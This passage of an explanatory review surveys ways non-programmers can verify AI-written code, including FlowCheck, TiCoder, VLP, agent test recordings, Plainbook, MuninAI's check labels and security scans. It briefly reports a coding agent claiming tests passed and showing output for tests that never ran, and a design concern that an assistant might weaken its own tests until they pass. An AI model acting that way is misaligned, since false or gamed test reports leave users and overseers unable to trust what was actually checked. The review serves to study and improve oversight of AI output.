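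*FlowCheck* tested its tool on four small apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. Each app had 14 to 21 rules, and an AI agent deliberately broke about half of them, producing 30 faults. The tool found all 30 and raised no false alarms. Three AI models also searched the same code for bugs, using three increasingly detailed prompts. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed prompt, found 26.

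FlowCheck had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the rules that the faults broke, while the models had only the name of a similar app or a list of its features. The result shows that FlowCheck can reliably test a rule once someone has stated it, but not that it would find more faults than a model given the same rules.

No end user took part in the evaluation. The researchers plan a study with vibe coders, which will need to test whether people understand the template and think of the important rules. AI models could suggest some of these rules. When the researchers asked the three models to write constraints for the Amazon-like app, Claude found six of the app's seven faults, compared with five using its best ordinary prompt. DeepSeek V3 improved from three to five, and Gemini Pro from three to four. However, many of the constraints were invalid, often because they used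 the wrong name for part of the app.

FlowCheck also can't check timing, what an outside service sends back, or exact calculations. It tests only which inputs a value comes from, so the faulty loan calculator described earlier would pass a rule that the monthly payment must depend on the loan, the interest rate and the term. FlowCheck can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, two common frameworks that create much of the page while the app runs, and it has trouble with drag-and-drop. It could fully check only 48% of the 23 silent failures in the researchers' own catalogue.

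A rule can also be correct but too weak. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test revealed that the specification was too weak. If experts can approve such a rule, a shop owner might too, and then treat a program's passing it as stronger evidence than it is.

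### Approving examples

Some people find it easier to judge an example than to write a rule. Lahiri describes a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person might want 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, while another might want 1, 3, 4, dropping any number that appeared twice. An AI can write plausible code for either, and only the user knows which is right.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder around such examples. The AI writes several versions of a program and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and an expected result. TiCoder runs every test on every version and shows the user the test that best separates them, using this score:

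score = smaller group ÷ larger group

A test divides the versions into those that pass it and those that fail it. With five versions, a test that splits them two to three scores 0.67, and one that splits them one to four scores 0.25. If all five pass, the score is zero, because the user's answer couldn't help choose between them. The user says whether the test's expected result is right, and TiCoder discards the versions that conflict with the answer.

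Fifteen people tested the idea on three short Python tasks. Lahiri, one of TiCoder's authors, later called them professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of the 15 as academics. For each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five; GPT-3.5 had supplied the four faulty ones. Each person did one task without tests, one by approving or rejecting two tests, and one by supplying the expected results for two tests. They could run the code in all three conditions.

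| | No tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Supplying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving tests made people significantly more accurate (p = .001). People were also more accurate when they supplied results, but that improvement could be due to chance. Both methods reduced mental load. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

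When people approved tests, their accuracy rose much more than their confidence, which is the opposite of an illusion of verification. Average confidence, rated out of 20, was equivalent to about 68% without tests and 80% with them. These ratings aren't probabilities, but they suggest that people without tests were too confident on average, while the confidence of those who approved tests roughly matched their accuracy. Some people could still have been both wrong and very sure, which the averages would not show.

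Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs. Participants who answered correctly therefore had fewer programs to examine, which probably explains part of the improvement. In ordinary use, all the AI's programs might share the same fault, and then no test could separate them.

One task shows why approving an answer can be easier than producing it. Participants had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the suggested answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the AI had suggested it. Participants didn't approve every suggestion, though. In another task, everyone asked to approve or reject two wrong results rejected both.

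If a user gives a wrong answer about a test, TiCoder discards every correct program and shows only faulty ones that agree with the user's mistake. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip tests they aren't sure about.

### Highlighting what may be wrong

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system, VLP, which shows people a description of the whole program and directs them to the parts most likely to be wrong. VLP translates Python code into stiff but readable English, such as "There is a calculate_score function, whose input is a decimal". It uses fixed rules for most of the translation, so the description is less likely than an AI's summary to leave out a fault.

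An AI model then compares the description with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and generates questions about them. The user can accept a suggested correction, keep the line, or explain what they meant. Once the user is satisfied, VLP searches for inputs that would make the code break the agreed rules.

Yuan and colleagues first studied about 400 bugs in code from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They judged that people could recognise 82% to 83% of the bugs from the English description. Nearly half of these came from gaps in the request, which the model had filled with reasonable guesses. For example, a model might drop records that the user expected to keep.

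Yuan and colleagues then had eight people use VLP and three other methods, including TiCoder. Four were programmers and four had little programming experience. Each person used every method on two tasks where the AI's first attempts had failed the tests. On longer tasks, people produced correct programs more often with VLP than with faster methods, but VLP slowed them down on short tasks. They also rated VLP highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in the code.

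With only 16 attempts per method, a few lucky or unlucky ones could change the ranking. The trial also used only programs that started out faulty, so it couldn't show how often VLP leads people to doubt or damage correct code.

VLP's most impressive figures come from simulated users. The share of correct programs, which initially ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% depending on the model and benchmark, rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. The simulated user was an AI model that could see a correct solution, whereas a real user may not know the answer to every question. The simulated user could also change only the lines VLP highlighted, so these results mainly measure how well VLP chose those lines. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that matches parts of the request to lines of the description, GPT-5.4's success on a set of hard tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%.

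A real user might find faults outside the highlighted lines, or might stop looking there because nothing is highlighted. The trial can't show which, because nobody used the same description without the highlights.

With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about nine questions per ordinary programming task and 86 per finance task. About 66% of the questions on ordinary tasks and 55% of those on finance tasks led to a change in the code. In Anthropic's test of command approvals, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more requests. People answering 86 questions could also become less careful, although they may think harder about what they want from a program than about a routine command.

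### Recordings and tests from the AI

In most commercial products, by contrast, the AI does the testing and gives the user evidence of it. Google (2025) said at the release of its coding tool Antigravity that screenshots and browser recordings let users verify the agent's logic "at a glance". The coding agent Devin can send a video of its tests "as proof", according to Devin's *Testing & Video Recordings*. In February 2026, Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announced agents that attach videos, screenshots and logs to the changes they propose.

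A recording of an agent using a program is better evidence than a written claim that everything works, because the user can see the program respond. Watching it is also quicker than testing the program. But the agent chooses what to try, so the recording can miss problems. Nelle and Robbins, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, describe an agent that made a label show how many errors a file contained. The agent tested the label on a file with several errors and another with none. Those tests wouldn't show whether the label reads "Found 1 errors" when there is only one.

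The recorded program may also differ from the delivered one. In another of Nelle and Robbins' examples, the agent temporarily bypassed a setting that hid the page it needed to test, then restored the setting before submitting its work. The bypass was a sensible way to reach the page, but the recording couldn't show whether the right people could open the page once the setting was restored.

Written evidence is easier to get wrong. In *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the agent had reported successful tests and shown their output although the tests had never run. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why users might want the system that runs the tests, rather than the model, to record the results.

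App builders for non-programmers offer similar tests. Base44's testing agent suggests tests based on the app and the chat history. The user can remove suggestions or write tests in ordinary language, such as adding a product to the cart and checking out. The agent follows the steps in a browser and lists the problems it finds. If the code has changed since a test last ran, Base44 marks the result out of date. This could remind users to recheck old features after a new prompt.

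These tests leave gaps. Base44's agent signs in automatically, so it can't test the login. It also can't upload a file, read a one-time code or make a real payment. It starts every test as a new visitor with no existing data, so it might miss a bug that lets one customer open another's orders. Replit's agent asks the user to take over when it can't continue, most often because it needs to log in to an account. If the user doesn't respond within ten minutes, the agent skips the step, which can end the test.

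These companies offer examples of what their agents can do, but no trials of whether users catch more errors when they have the evidence. A simple experiment would be to give people faulty apps and compare those who watch the agent's recording with those who spend the same time trying the app. Some faults should be visible in the recording, and others should appear only outside it.

### Checks that repeat the mistake

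Tests that take their expected results from the code can confirm its mistakes, as they would for the faulty loan calculator. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that, when given a faulty function, wrote a test that expected the answer "false". When given the correct version, it wrote a test that expected "true". The first test would pass the faulty function and fail a repaired one.

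Such mistakes can make AI-written tests much less useful. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study of small functions in which generating tests from faulty code cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Some tests still caught the fault, so generated tests don't always expect the faulty behavior. But a test that does expect it will pass on the faulty code, which would mislead people who judge tests by how many pass.

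The same thing can happen when a model reviews code without writing tests. In *FlowCheck*'s comparison, models sometimes found a planted fault and then dismissed it. One found that a shop limited the quantity of one product to 99 but did not limit the others, and dismissed this as probably intentional. Another ignored a fault affecting business customers because the code set the current customer's type to "free". Both inferred what the owner wanted from the program itself.

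Giving the model the request without the code can reduce this problem. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) asked five models to work out the correct behaviour for ten real bugs from written requirements alone. Their answers followed the requirements more closely than they followed the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement after comparing the faulty code with its repair, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered, which few users' prompts would do.

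*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that tests based on a plain-language description caught more faults, but not enough to be reliable, and people still had to check the expected results. The chat history that Base44 uses may therefore help, since it contains the user's requests, but only if the user mentioned the requirement and the model understood it.

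### A second model and a smaller table

In *Plainbook* (2026), de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues present a data-analysis tool for people who can't read code. Users describe each step in ordinary language, and an AI writes the code, which stays hidden unless they ask to see it. The descriptions remain in the document, so anyone who receives it can read what each step is supposed to do.

Plainbook can use an AI model to check whether the code for a step matches its description. In one example, the code was supposed to count the years in which each national football team had played, and the model found that it counted some years twice. De Alfaro and colleagues warn that the model that wrote the code is very likely to approve it, so they recommend using a different one for the check. A second model may not make the same mistake, but if the description is ambiguous, it may interpret it the same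 way as the first and approve code that doesn't do what the user wanted.

Plainbook also lets users run the same code on simpler data. In the football example, a user could ask for a table containing one country that played three matches in two different years. Even without programming knowledge, they could see that the answer should be two and reliably check the code's output against it. The correct answer would be hard to work out from decades of international results.

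Users can also compare stages of an analysis, for example to check that every match is still there after a step that should only have rearranged the data. These tests help find lost or duplicated records, but they can't reveal a problem that the user hasn't thought to include in the data or the question.

De Alfaro and colleagues used Plainbook for the main analyses of a university committee that one of them served on. They report that people with little coding experience could use it, and that testing on simpler data was essential for complex steps. This suggests the method is practical, but they had no comparison group and didn't count the errors people found or missed, so we can't tell from this work how much the checks improved the analyses.

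### Labels that say what was checked

When an assistant produces code in several languages, users may not know that it checked some of the programs more thoroughly than others. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe an assistant for research groups that labels each piece of code by the check it received:

| Label | What happened | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The system ran the Python code in a sandbox | The code could use the wrong formula, variable or unit |
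| Compiled | The system checked that the C++ code was valid and that its types of data fitted together | The code could also crash when it runs |
| Linted | The system checked the R code for certain errors without running it | The code could also fail on its first run |

The language determines the check, so the model can't choose an easier one. Without a label, a scientist might assume the R code had run successfully because the assistant's Python code always does. The difference matters especially for charts. A script that plots the wrong column can pass linting without warning, but when the system runs it, the scientist can look at the chart.

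Fischer and colleagues leave the final check to the user. When their assistant repairs code, it has no access to tests it has written itself, because it might approve its own work by weakening them until they pass. The tests must come from the specification or from a separate step.

The paper's main evaluation concerns questions about scientific literature, so it doesn't show how people respond to the labels. Someone who knows what "linted" means may look more closely at the R code, while others may see any label as a mark of approval. A plainer label, such as "ran without errors; results not checked", might prevent this. Researchers could easily compare the two labels by asking people which programs they would use without further checks.

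### Security scans and warnings

Security scans can look for problems that a preview doesn't show, such as a missing database rule, but non-programmers can't easily judge the results. Lovable's first scan, for example, would pass a database whose access rule didn't work.

A pass can still be useful evidence. Suppose 90 of 100 apps protect their databases properly, five have no rule and five have a faulty one. A scan that checks only whether a rule exists would pass 95 apps, of which 90 are safe. Passing therefore raises the chance that an app's database is safe from 90% to about 95%. It provides almost no evidence about passwords, payments or the rest of the app. Owners would be overconfident if they were more certain than that or assumed the result covered the whole app.

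As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have tested whether passing a scan has this effect on people who use app builders. Studies of the scanners can't answer the question, because they measure which flaws the software finds. Records of how many owners run a scan or press a button to fix its findings wouldn't answer it either, because an owner might fix every listed problem and then stop looking for others.

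Warnings raise a different problem, because people have to take them seriously without believing every one. The unfiltered list in the audit of 200 live apps, for example, had many false alarms. A non-programmer who asks an agent to fix everything on such a list may let it change code that was already safe. One who has seen several false alarms may publish despite a real warning. People may also ignore sound recommendations, as one of the professional developers using Copilot did.

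A trial could give owners some safe apps and some with known flaws, only some of which the scan detects. One group would see the scan's result and another would not. Researchers would count how many people in each group fixed the flaws, published unsafe apps or held back safe ones, and ask them how sure they were. The apps whose flaws the scan misses matter most for measuring false confidence. If people who see a pass publish more of these apps than people who see no result, the scan has made them less careful.
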